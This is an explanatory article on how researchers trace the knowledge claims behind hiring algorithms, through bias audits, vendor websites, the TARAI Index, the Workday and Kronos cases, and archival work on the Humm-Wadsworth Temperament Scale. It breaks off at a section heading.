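# Tracing the knowledge claims behind hiring algorithms: archives, interviews and ethnography

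## What a hiring product claims to know about applicants

A hiring tool is software that finds, scores, ranks or rejects job applicants. Some hiring tools follow rules that a person wrote, and others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Many employers buy their tools from a vendor, a company that builds and sells them. The output goes to the recruiter, who finds and screens candidates, and the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee and usually makes the final choice. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. In May 2023, more than 60 of the hundred largest US companies were customers of one vendor, HireVue.

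Every hiring tool depends on a knowledge claim, a stated or implied claim that certain data can be used to learn something about an applicant. A vendor might claim that a few computer games reveal who will do well in a bank, or that a voice recording reveals who is conscientious. Somebody proposed the idea, other people tested or attacked it, and at some point a vendor built a product on it. Researchers who trace these histories want to know where a claim came from, who has criticised it, and what happens to it once recruiters start working with the scores. Bias audits, the usual check on hiring tools, don't cover these questions.

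### The four stages of hiring

Researchers commonly divide hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, following *Help Wanted*, a report by Rieke and Bogen (2018) for the US nonprofit Upturn. In sourcing, the employer gets people to apply, using tools that place job advertisements or search online profiles and suggest people for a recruiter to approach. Upturn (2021), in slides for an Illinois task force, described screening as filtering out some applicants and putting the rest in order of priority. Screening tools include résumé parsers, which extract degrees, past jobs and years of experience, as well as coding tests, personality questionnaires and online games. Interviewing is direct contact with the candidate, although some employers now have candidates record answers on video for software to score. Selection covers the final offer and the background checks and negotiation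 around it.

An applicant may meet a different tool at each stage of hiring, and the output of one tool is often the input of the next. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, give the example of a company that uses one tool to invite people to apply and another to rank their résumés. The company wants to hire more women, so it checks the ranking tool for gendered language and corrects it. If the first tool invited mostly men, the corrected tool still ranks a pool of mostly men, and an auditor who looked only at the ranking would find nothing wrong.

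### One claim, taken apart

Vendors of screening tools often claim, in some form, that the résumés of successful employees predict who will succeed. This claim has four parts.

The data are the easy part: the text of the résumés of current employees and of new applicants.

A hiring tool also needs a target, the outcome it predicts. Somebody has to choose a measure of "success" that a computer can count, such as a manager's rating, two years without quitting, or current employment at the company. Each choice produces a different tool, even if all of them are advertised as predicting success. The vendor pymetrics, for example, scores applicants on games. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it trains a separate model for each client. The positive examples are at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the client, and the negative examples are random profiles from the pymetrics database.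 The model learns to tell the client's chosen employees apart from other people who have played the games, which may well be useful but is not the same as learning to tell good employees from bad ones.

A hiring product connects its data to its target through a construct, the quality that a test supposedly measures, such as ability, personality or job fit. Nobody can observe job fit directly. HireVue defines it as "the optimal combination of personality traits, cognitive ability, and competency areas" for a set of job roles, and those three components are also constructs.

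The last element is the assumption, meaning whatever must be true for the claim to hold. The résumé claim assumes that the employer has identified its successful people correctly, that what made them succeed leaves some mark on a résumé, and that the pattern carries over to people the company has not met. The second of these is easy to misjudge. A firm that has always hired from the same five universities will find them on the résumés of its best employees, but also on those of its worst. It also does not know how the people it turned away would have done.

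Some assumptions lie deeper, in the practice of measuring people at all. Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, argue that algorithmic assessments inherit four of them from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with tests and scales:

1. The attribute stays the same across time and situations.
2. There is a true value of it to find.
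3. If a person's scores differ from one occasion to the next, the difference is measurement error.
4. A number can represent the attribute meaningfully.

They think all of this is reasonable for lifting a given weight, but not for teamwork or creativity, because a person works well with some colleagues in some settings, and that variation is part of what an employer would want to know. Their argument is conceptual and rests on earlier literature; they did not test any tool. A vendor could answer that people may still differ in how well they work with others on average, and that this average is enough to make a score useful. Deciding whether it is enough for a particular job requires evidence.

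Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning that somebody gives to a score. Predictive validity, the correlation between scores and later job performance, is narrower and easier to measure. If that correlation were zero for the résumé tool, the claim that its scores predict performance would be false, however sensible it sounded. A solid correlation would support the claim, but the scores might still predict performance for a different reason than the one the vendor gives.

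### What a bias audit measures

A bias audit is a check of whether a tool selects legally protected groups at different rates. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the highest one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6$$

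Under the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error and require a result of at least 1.96. Here the pooled selection rate is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.07 and the result is about 2.9, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women selected, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the result would fall to about 0.9 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

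New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and compares the share of each group that scores above it. The employer must publish the results, but the rule contains no pass mark.

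One of the rule's worked examples concerns an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the invented data, 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants, a ratio of 0.58. The auditor can compute these figures without knowing what culture fit is, how the tool scores it, or whether people with high scores turned out to be better colleagues. A commenter in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, sent to the city while it was drafting the rule, cited the professional standards for psychological testing and objected that nobody can judge bias without also considering whether the scores are valid.

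A tool can do well in a bias audit even if the vendor's claim about what it measures is false. For example, a program that selected applicants by coin toss would pick about half of every group, so its impact ratios would be close to 1 even if a vendor sold it as a detector of leadership potential. An impact ratio of 0.6 also does not by itself prove that a score is unrelated to the job.

The ratio depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Across all of them, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. When the researchers took each position separately, as US guidelines do, 10.62% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio under 0.8 that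 was also statistically significant. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a plain summary by the same researchers, explains that a tool can look fair on average if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. The New York rule allows this kind of averaging, since an auditor may use pooled records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues' study is the largest so far of hiring tools in actual use, but they note that they did not measure whether the game data predict anything about work.

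US practice connects the two questions, but only in one direction. Decades-old federal guidelines on employee selection set out how an employer whose procedure has adverse impact can show that it is still job-related. An employer with good ratios doesn't have to show this. The link is now weakening. In 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the ratio, were unconstitutional. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its selection guidelines. The National Law Review reported a planned effective date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

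### The matrix of Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury

Sloane and colleagues built their proposal around this gap. Their central example is a tool that scores video interviews for trustworthiness by inferring emotion from faces. An auditor can check whether it treats men and women alike, and correct it if not. But the tool depends on the idea that signs such as facial expressions or pupil dilation reveal a person's inner state, and that this state predicts how they will work. If that idea is wrong, they argue, it makes no sense to ask whether the tool works as intended, because the intention is faulty.

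They instead offer a matrix, in effect a form with seven entries that an auditor fills in for a single hiring tool. For each entry, they propose a question and a way of answering it. Developers, hiring managers and job seekers can also use the matrix.

| Element | What the auditor finds out | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Its name | Read the sales copy |
| Funnel stage | Where in the four stages it operates | Read the sales copy and match it to the list of stages |
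| Goal | What its makers intend it for | Read the sales copy; interview developers and hiring managers |
| Data | What data go into training, testing and running it | Interview developers and hiring managers; inspect the data |
| Function | How it works and what it optimises for | Interview developers and hiring managers; inspect the models and the product |
| Assumption | Why it should be useful, and how applicant data supposedly relate to the hiring manager's goals | Interview developers and hiring managers |
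| Epistemological roots | Where the assumptions come from, their intellectual lineage, and the critiques of that lineage | Archival research; interviews with developers and hiring managers; ethnography of both |

Anyone with a web browser can complete the first two rows in a few minutes. Completing the data and function rows requires the vendor's cooperation, and the last row could take a researcher months.

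Sloane and colleagues use "epistemological roots" to mean the claims to knowledge on which a tool rests. They also ask about lineage, the chain of people, tests, theories and texts through which an assumption reached a product. Even the résumé has a lineage. Employers treat it as a fair stand-in for the applicant, and Sloane and colleagues point out that this is a convention with a long history, which somebody should examine. They trace tools that infer personality from tone of voice to older psychological schemes that sort people into types, and to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the body.

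They name three kinds of research for establishing a lineage. Archival research is the study of surviving records, such as letters, test manuals, company files, trade journals and court papers. Interviews in this field are mostly semi-structured, meaning the researcher prepares questions but leaves room to follow up on the answers. Ethnography is long observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews and documents. These methods suit different questions. A 1930s test manual may contain the same idea as a modern product, but it cannot show whether the product's developers ever heard of the test. Researchers can ask the developers, who may never have wondered where the idea came from. Neither source is much help in finding out whether a recruiter follows, disputes or ignores the score.

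Sloane and colleagues completed the matrix for four commercial screening tools. They chose one for each of four things that such tools try to assess: experience; skill, which people learn; ability, which they treat as a hidden mental capacity; and personality.

| | Hiretual | Codility | pymetrics | Humantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Experience | Skill | Ability | Personality |
| Data | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, a proprietary database | Coding exercises | Game scores of applicants and workers | Résumé, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
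| Function | Profiles people to match them to jobs | Screens people in or out by test performance | Screens people in or out by game performance | Profiles personality to match people to jobs |
| Assumption | A professional and social profile can be matched to job fit | Performance on a code test predicts job skills | Gameplay predicts job success | Personality is a good predictor of job fit |
| Epistemological roots | Social network theory: a person's connections reveal their identity | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability | Eugenics: intelligence and ability are innate, and testing can reveal them | Personality types: personality is stable over time and predicts performance |

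The form is useful because its bottom row distinguishes products with similar functions. Codility and pymetrics both select applicants based on how they perform on a computer, so an auditor who looked only at function would group them together. In the paper's account, though, they have very different origins. A programmer who writes code in a test is doing part of the job, whereas relating a game score to any job requires a theory of hidden abilities.

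That row also has the least evidence behind it. The authors drew on public information about the products and on archival and historical research into claims that hiring tools commonly make. They interviewed no developers or hiring managers for it and did no fieldwork, although they prescribe both methods for it. As a result, each entry names an old idea that resembles the tool's assumption but doesn't identify the people and texts that would connect the two. The pymetrics entry is the most serious of the four and the only one in the table with a critique, a note that social scientists have debunked innate ability and see such abilities as socially constructed. A resemblance between ideas can't establish whether pymetrics' games descend from eugenics. For Humantic, the critique appears elsewhere in the article, where the authors mention growing disagreement among psychologists over how stable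 personality is, which also gives auditors something to test.

None of this conflicts with what the authors say about their own work. They call the matrix "just that, a proposal" and ask other researchers to apply it to see whether it reduces harm. They also foresee the main obstacle, which is that auditors inside a company can reach the models and the developers but have reasons not to question the company's basic assumptions, while outside auditors are freer to question them but seldom get full access. The authors wrote in 2022 that companies have no general duty to reveal which hiring tools they use, so an outsider usually starts from the advertising, case studies and trademark filings that vendors choose to publish.

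## Finding the claims in vendors' documents

Most of this material is on the vendor's website, and the vendor can change it at any time, so a researcher starts by saving dated copies. The researcher then separates what the tool does, what the vendor claims about it, and the assumptions the claim depends on, because advertising copy tends to mix them.

Workday, for example, makes software that many large employers use to collect and manage job applications. According to a May 2025 court order, reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, works out how far they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". The order describes what the feature does, but Workday made its claim in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying that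 its AI looks only at the qualifications in the application, compares them with those the employer asked for, and is not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability.

The assumptions appear in neither text, so the reader has to infer them. For the tool to work, the posting must list the skills that the job needs, people who have those skills must mention them, and the software must recognise the words they use. The first assumption can fail when a manager copies an old posting that asks for skills nobody on the team uses any more. The list is also only a reader's guess, since Workday's engineers may have made other assumptions or never considered the matter.

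### Eighteen vendors in April 2019

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) surveyed vendors across the market this way. They took the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and added 22 more from the Upturn report on hiring algorithms and a report by the research firm RedThread. They dropped 39 companies without an English-language website, then every company that did not assess applicants at the screening stage, which left 45. They then removed 22 that used no obvious predictive technology or offered no explicit assessment, and 5 that published too little to be classified, leaving 18 vendors. Because of that last exclusion, the sample leans towards companies that publish more about what they do.

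For each vendor they recorded the type of assessment, the outcome it was meant to predict, the data behind it, any information about validation, and any claim about bias. They followed every internal link, downloaded the reports and white papers, and watched the webinars. They did not ask for product demonstrations, because they wanted to know what anyone could find out.

The US federal guidelines on employee selection accept several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The scores may correlate with job results such as sales, the test may resemble the work itself, or it may measure a trait that the job requires. Thirteen of the 18 websites had no validation information. ActiView and Plum.io claimed to have validated their assessments, Koru gave some description of its validation, and pymetrics offered a small case study. Only Good&Co published several studies, but they covered its psychological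 questionnaire and not the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". The algorithm is much closer to what an employer would be paying for.

The vendors made ambitious claims. For example, 8 and Above, one of the 13, offered to profile more than 60 traits, and its sample profile came from a 30-second video.

Vendors wrote more about bias than about validation. Fifteen mentioned bias, and seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products. Of those seven, four (HireVue, myInterview, PredictiveHire and Yobs) had no validation information on their sites. Raghavan and colleagues point to the law as a likely reason. A vendor that keeps the ratios between groups' selection rates above four-fifths also spares its clients the work of validating the test, which makes validation a business decision.

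A vendor with nothing on its website may still have a technical report that it shows to clients, as the researchers acknowledge, so the count of 13 doesn't show that those products were untested. Much of the claim may also be decided by the client rather than the vendor. Eight vendors built assessments from data on the client's own employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the outcome that defined "success", such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. For those tools, the website describes only a procedure. The findings also describe April 2019 only, and some of the products have changed a good deal since.

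### The TARAI Index

The largest recent collection of this kind is the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index, a free public database that Mona Sloane's lab at the University of Virginia launched in November 2025. Sloane also co-wrote the matrix for tracing a tool's assumptions. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, explain how the team built the index.

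The team began by interviewing recruiters, other human resources staff and developers of hiring software in the United States, Canada, Australia, India and England. Between 2021 and 2025 it held over 100 semi-structured interviews on Zoom, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes. From these the team got a list of products in use and an idea of what recruiters wanted to know about them.

Many of the recruiters could not explain how their tools reached a result. A technical recruiter said that some candidates rank high although they do not fit the role, and "you typically don't have answers" as to why. An independent recruiter said rankings are sometimes no more than "an arbitrary sorting mechanism". A sales director at a staffing agency complained that ranking by résumé rewards people who stuff theirs with keywords. A former corporate recruiter said he could not tell whether a tool was working as it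 should. The team found its interviewees through professional networks, direct requests and LinkedIn, and does not report how many of them held each view, so the interviews cannot show how common these complaints are.

To choose products, the researchers combined the interviews with the exhibitor lists of the Human Resources Technologies Conference in Las Vegas from 2021 to 2024. Screening the 1,069 exhibitors for recruiting products left 450. The team kept the 113 products that appeared in both the interviews and the lists, or several times in either. This method favours products that are well known or heavily marketed, and would miss a tool that an employer built for itself.

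The team then read each product's website as a primary source. They searched the sites with Google and ChatGPT, checked the results against the cited text and entered the data by hand. Each entry mainly records what the product does, what the vendor claims, what the claim assumes, and how clearly the vendor describes the AI.

When looking at function, the researchers cared most about whether the AI could affect an applicant's chances. Some products eliminate people who don't meet a fixed requirement, such as having a licence or being willing to relocate. Others score a skill, and others rank the eligible candidates. Vendors often call all of these "AI", although a question that screens out people without a visa works very differently from a model that ranks the rest. Loxo, which sells software for tracking applicants, explained its automation step by step on its website but attributed its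 candidate ranking to "proprietary algorithms".

The claims fell into three broad clusters: saving recruiters time, handling hiring from end to end, and the powers of the AI itself.

#### The 24 assumptions

After filling in the entries, the researchers read all the assumptions together, sorted them into 24 clusters, and combined the clusters into four broader groups.

| What the assumptions concern | Example | Share |
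|---|---|---|
| How recruiters and candidates interact with the products | Chatbots can converse appropriately and effectively with candidates | 13.04% |
| How people interact with the products' outputs | AI can determine from job materials who fits a role best | 17.39% |
| How the products and their AI function | AI can accurately extract the relevant information from résumés | 34.78% |
| How practitioners understand the AI's outputs | People understand an AI ranking and will evaluate it critically | 34.78% |

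The percentages in the last column seem to be shares of the list of assumptions, not of the products, because they correspond to 3, 4, 8 and 8 out of 23, one fewer than the 24 clusters. They don't mean that a third of hiring tools assume that recruiters question rankings.

A more serious caution is that Simpson and colleagues, not the vendors, wrote the list. They call the entries "our interpretation" of the assumptions behind each product, based on comparing its website with what they had learned about recruiting. One recruiter who tried the database immediately objected to the entry "AI can produce more appealing written content than humans", and appreciated the explanatory text above each category, which was a reminder that the words were an assumption and not the vendor's claim.

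Different readers could attribute different assumptions to the same product. The Index has an entry for CodeSignal, which tests programmers, and the paper describes the company as treating personality or test-taking ability as "definitive indicators of candidate fit". In the 2022 matrix, the entry for Codility, which also tests programmers, was only that performance on a code test predicts job skills. Codility could accept that description. I doubt that CodeSignal, or any vendor, would agree that its test is definitive, and an employer can find a test useful without believing that it is. The products differ, but much of the gap between the entries comes from how strongly somebody worded them. Simpson and colleagues settled disagreements in group discussion. They don't report how often two readers agreed or describe a way for vendors to correct an entry.

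A researcher who misidentifies the assumption behind a vendor's tool will look for its history in the wrong place. "Personality determines job fit" leads back to personality testing, while "people who code well in a test code well at work" leads back to the simpler practice of asking a tradesman for a sample of his work.

#### What "clear" means

The clarity rating depends on whether the website explains what the AI is for and how it works. A product is "clear" if the website explains both, "unclear" if it explains neither, and "somewhat clear" if the description is vague or contradictory. Products without AI have their own label.

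The rating applies only to the description, so a vendor can earn a "clear" by explaining in plain language how its software detects leadership potential in a voice, without any evidence that the software can do it. Buyers may overlook this. One human resources director who tested the database said he would choose his three candidates for purchase by going through the products labelled "clear" and then perhaps trying a demonstration. The researchers list this as a flaw in their method.

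Testing also exposed the weakness of relying on websites. A technology developer at one workshop said of an advertised feature that "it doesn't even exist, or it barely exists", and a recruiter described products that were only a landing page and some mock-up screens. The Index also missed AI that did exist. It had labelled ADP, a large vendor of payroll and personnel software, as having no AI, which confused a manager who used ADP's AI more than that of any other system. When the team checked again, they found that a candidate-ranking service they had taken for another company's add-on was ADP's own.

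### How HireVue's claim about faces disappeared

Vendors' websites change, so Raghavan and colleagues cited a stored copy of at least one pymetrics page. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps dated copies of a large part of the web, and comparing copies of the same page can show that a vendor has given up a claim. The best-known case is HireVue, which gave up its analysis of applicants' faces.

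HireVue records applicants answering questions on video, and its software used to analyse the picture as well as the answers. In April 2019 the company promised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its website. That year the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, that HireVue judged people on their appearance with "an opaque, proprietary algorithm".

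Scientists had already criticized the idea behind such products. Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024), in *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy*, link them to the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of six universal emotions, each with its own facial expression. They cite Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, who concluded that this tradition offers too little evidence for the claims of facial analysis vendors. Raghavan and colleagues cite research suggesting that nobody can reliably infer emotion from a face, especially across cultures, and studies in which commercial face software was less accurate for some races and for one gender. Other critics have compared facial analysis with physiognomy.

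Critics again inferred the link to Ekman, this time for a whole class of products. The theory of emotion may also come from a supplier rather than from HireVue. Raghavan and colleagues note that hiring vendors often buy face analysis from specialist firms such as Affectiva, because it is expensive to build, and then lack the means to audit it. When a vendor does this, a researcher needs the supplier's documents too.

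By February 2023, when Grenier and Chartier-Edwards collected the text of HireVue's website, the company had dropped the video analysis. On the site, HireVue told employers that the product could "support your diversity goals" and said it wanted to evolve with customers, jobseekers, ethicists and legal advisers. It still offered recorded interviews, voice analysis and games. More recently, The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va.’s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process* reported that HireVue's AI analyses only spoken language. So HireVue stopped using applicants' faces as data but continued to claim that software can assess an applicant from a recorded interview.

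The copies don't establish why. Grenier and Chartier-Edwards credit new regulation, lawsuits and public anger. The student newspaper mentions an Illinois law that it says prohibits AI in some interviews. Raghavan and colleagues describe that law as requiring notice and consent, which is a weaker reason to remove a feature. HireVue might also have found that analyzing faces added little to its predictions. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need internal records or interviews with the people who made the decision. Simpson and colleagues also point out that a vendor can change its advertising without changing its software.

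### What courts and regulators can obtain

An agency with subpoena power can demand documents that a vendor doesn't publish. In *EEOC v. Kronos*, a woman with hearing and speech impairments applied to a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia, took a personality test from the vendor Kronos, and was turned down. She complained about Kroger, and the EEOC then subpoenaed Kronos. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could have the vendor's material on whether the test was valid, even material that wasn't specific to Kroger. The court refused a request for material on race, since the woman had complained of disability discrimination. Government investigators who obtain validation studies this way have to keep them confidential, so outsiders see them only if they appear in a public court filing.

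*Mobley v. Workday* has so far been less useful to people who want to read a vendor's tests. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used Workday's tools. The judge threw out the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people like those already there. Workday denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, the tool assumes that current staff are a good model for the next hire, which differs from the assumption in Workday's public statement.

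A June 2026 ruling bears on the same statement. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the judge let the plaintiffs pursue the argument that the software can weed out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. Even if a program does not use disability as a category, its results can still depend on signs of disability in a résumé.

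Workday says publicly that it tests for such problems. "We rigorously test our products", it said in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar in June 2026. The plaintiffs asked for the tests and did not get them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises the order of May 29, 2026. The judge accepted that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not sent the results to a regulator. Mentioning the bias testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The judge also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday did not control.

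The plaintiffs won access to the reports Workday files with the government about its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools it sells. In an earlier dispute, reproduced in CounselStack's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), they had asked for the group membership of the people whose data was used to check certain models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted the answer. It is therefore unclear how anyone compared groups for those models.

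Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction. If vendors follow the advice, future lawsuits will reveal less than *Kronos* did.

Even so, the case has revealed facts about the products that advertising tends to hide. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, and with it Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday stressed in a filing of November 10, 2026 that two different companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Workday has a legal reason to stress this, because it wants the court to see separate products and not one policy. The information is still valuable to historians, because anyone tracing "Workday's AI"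 has at least two lineages to follow, one of which starts at another firm.

The same filings show that a product description reveals little about how the product is used, because each customer switches the features on and configures them. Workday says the plaintiffs who gave statements had applied to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and got the same rejections or silence from both. This is the company's argument and not a finding, but it is a reason not to read a feature list as a record of what happened to an applicant.

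As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Workday wants the judge to break up into individual cases. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action, which Workday also opposes. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

Disclosed documents can also go unread. In an order from the same case, available on Justia, the court noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents for several months after receiving them.

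### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 creates another set of records by requiring employers to publish the results of their bias audits. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The results are hard to collect because employers post them on their own websites, but the American Civil Liberties Union maintains a public list that anyone can add to.

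The audits give selection rates and impact ratios but do not explain the scores. In tracing a claim, they are mainly useful for linking a named employer to a tool at a known date, which vendors' customer lists rarely do reliably. The law also requires employers to tell candidates which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. These notices are short, but they are written for applicants rather than buyers, and a researcher can compare them with the sales copy.

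### Trademarks, patents and the missing origins

None of these documents contains much about where an idea came from. The TARAI Index records assumptions but has no field for their source, and Sloane told The Cavalier Daily that she was surprised by how much analysis it took just to establish a tool's purpose and assumptions. A vendor has little reason to put a theory's history on a sales page, particularly if the theory has had critics.

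Trademark and patent filings sometimes help. A trademark application must list the goods and services the name will cover, so it contains a short, dated statement of what the company meant to sell, in plainer and often more precise language than the advertising. In the United States, a company can apply before it has sold anything, so the filing is evidence of a plan.

A patent goes further, because the applicant must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. That can mean naming the inputs, the steps and the trait that the system is meant to estimate. Many patented methods never become products, however. The list of earlier patents and publications that a patent cites is often the most useful part for tracing where a claim came from. If a patent for a hiring game cites a psychological test from the 1970s, somebody involved in the application knew of that test,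 though it may have been the patent examiner rather than the inventor, since examiners add references of their own. US patents mark the references that the examiner added, and those that the applicant supplied are the ones to follow up first.

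## Tracing a test's history through archives

Once a patent or sales page names an older test, the researcher can trace it back through manuals, journal articles, advertisements, letters and personnel files. US employers have used personality tests to choose workers since the 1920s, so there is a lot of material to search.

The Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale, a questionnaire that two Californians published in 1935, is a good worked example. It grew out of a theory of mental illness, was sold to large American companies during a period of labour conflict, and was still in commercial use in 2006 with friendlier labels. The general procedure has five steps.

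1. Name the construct, in the language of the period as well as the vendor's. Someone looking for the ancestors of "job fit" in a journal from the 1930s should try "adjustment" and "temperament". The same word can also change its meaning. For the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, an introvert was someone who takes their bearings from their own mind and won't bend to circumstances. The literary scholar Merve Emre told Gross (2018), in an interview for the website Longreads, that people now mostly use the word for someone quiet.
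2. Find the instrument itself, with its scoring key and manual. A manual normally explains the theory and describes the norm group, the people whose scores serve as the yardstick for everyone else's. Publishers guard this material. Emre studied the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. In Downes.ca's *Uncovering The Secret History Of Myers-Briggs*, which reproduces an article of hers, she reports that anyone who wanted a hard copy first had to pay $1,695 for a week-long certification course.
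3. Work backwards through the authors, the works they cite, any licences, and any questions that also appear in older tests. Copied questions are better evidence the odder they are. Many unrelated tests might ask whether you sleep badly. If two of them ask "Do you like movie heroes?", as the Humm-Wadsworth scale did, somebody probably copied it.
4. Read what makers and buyers wrote to each other, in private papers, company files and the trade press. Davidson (2020), in *Personal Politics*, a history of personality traits, drew on the psychology archives at the University of Akron and on the records of the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson at Duke University. Trade journals are easier to reach, since the Internet Archive has scanned some of them.
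5. Collect the objections that people raised at the time, with their dates. A criticism from 1940 is evidence of what the makers of a test could have known in 1940, and a criticism from 2020 isn't.

Most researchers get their first names and dates from existing histories, such as Michael Zickar and John Kostek's chapter on personality testing within organisations, in a Routledge volume. They still have to check which records each history is based on.

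### A theory of mental illness goes to the personnel office

Doncaster Humm and Guy Wadsworth set out to measure temperament, the emotional side of personality. They took their theory from the American psychiatrist Aaron Rosanoff, who argued in the 1920s that mentally ill people differ from everyone else only in degree. He thought everyone has the same basic components, and that illness results when one of them is excessive. Practical Emotional Intelligence's *How the Humm Components were renamed* (2015), a blog post by an admirer of the scale, lists four components that Rosanoff named after illnesses: schizophrenia, epilepsy, hysteria and cyclodia, roughly what psychiatrists now call bipolar disorder. A fifth, the Normal, stood for the desire for order and for fitting in with society.

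Humm and Wadsworth split two of the illnesses into two components each, for a total of seven: Normal, Hysteroid, Manic, Depressive, Autistic, Paranoid and Epileptoid. An applicant for a factory job would get a score on each.

Severinsen's (2006) master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, *Investigation of the Humm Wadsworth Temperament Scale*, describes how Humm and Wadsworth built the questionnaire. They compiled about 2,000 questions, met Rosanoff, and with him picked the 221 that looked most promising. They tried these on groups of people and got reasonable results, but not good enough for judging job applicants. They then dropped the questions that had failed and added new ones, for a total of 318.

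To decide whether a question worked, the test's developers needed people whose temperament they already knew, and they assumed that an observer could recognise temperament from behaviour. They kept a question if it separated, for example, people whom somebody had judged paranoid from people whom nobody had. At best, the finished scale therefore reproduced those judgements. This part of the procedure did not compare anyone's answers with their work.

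The link to Rosanoff is secure. Severinsen relies on the makers' own 1935 article for this period, and they had a reason to play up their connection with a well-known psychiatrist. But they named Rosanoff in print during his lifetime, and later articles on the scale cite his *Manual of Psychiatry*.

Sources disagree on smaller facts, such as the two men's occupations. The blog post describes Humm as a statistician and Wadsworth as a clinical psychologist, while Severinsen describes Humm as the psychologist and Wadsworth as the statistician. Time's *Pegs that Fit*, published during the Second World War, describes Humm as a psychologist and Wadsworth as a vice president of the Southern California Gas Company. The historian Kira Lussier describes Wadsworth as a personnel manager, which fits Time's account, and that account appeared while both men were in business. Wadsworth's job matters because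 a gas company executive had employees to test and knew what other executives would buy.

Sources also give different reasons why Humm and Wadsworth built the scale. Cummings (2019), in an anniversary post for the Australian consulting firm Chandler Macleod, says they were responding to an employee's killing of his supervisor. According to Time, they launched their service after examining 350 unsatisfactory employees and finding that 80% had failed because of temperament, not lack of skill. Hoffarth (2018), in *Building The Hive*, a dissertation on corporate personality tests, cites the 1935 article for a third account, in which the two men were helping a public utility set up a new personnel programme. All three accounts could be true of the same gas company. But the company blog post describes the killing 85 years after the event and cites no source, so it is best to treat the story as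 folklore until somebody finds it in a newspaper or company file.

### Selling "normal" workers

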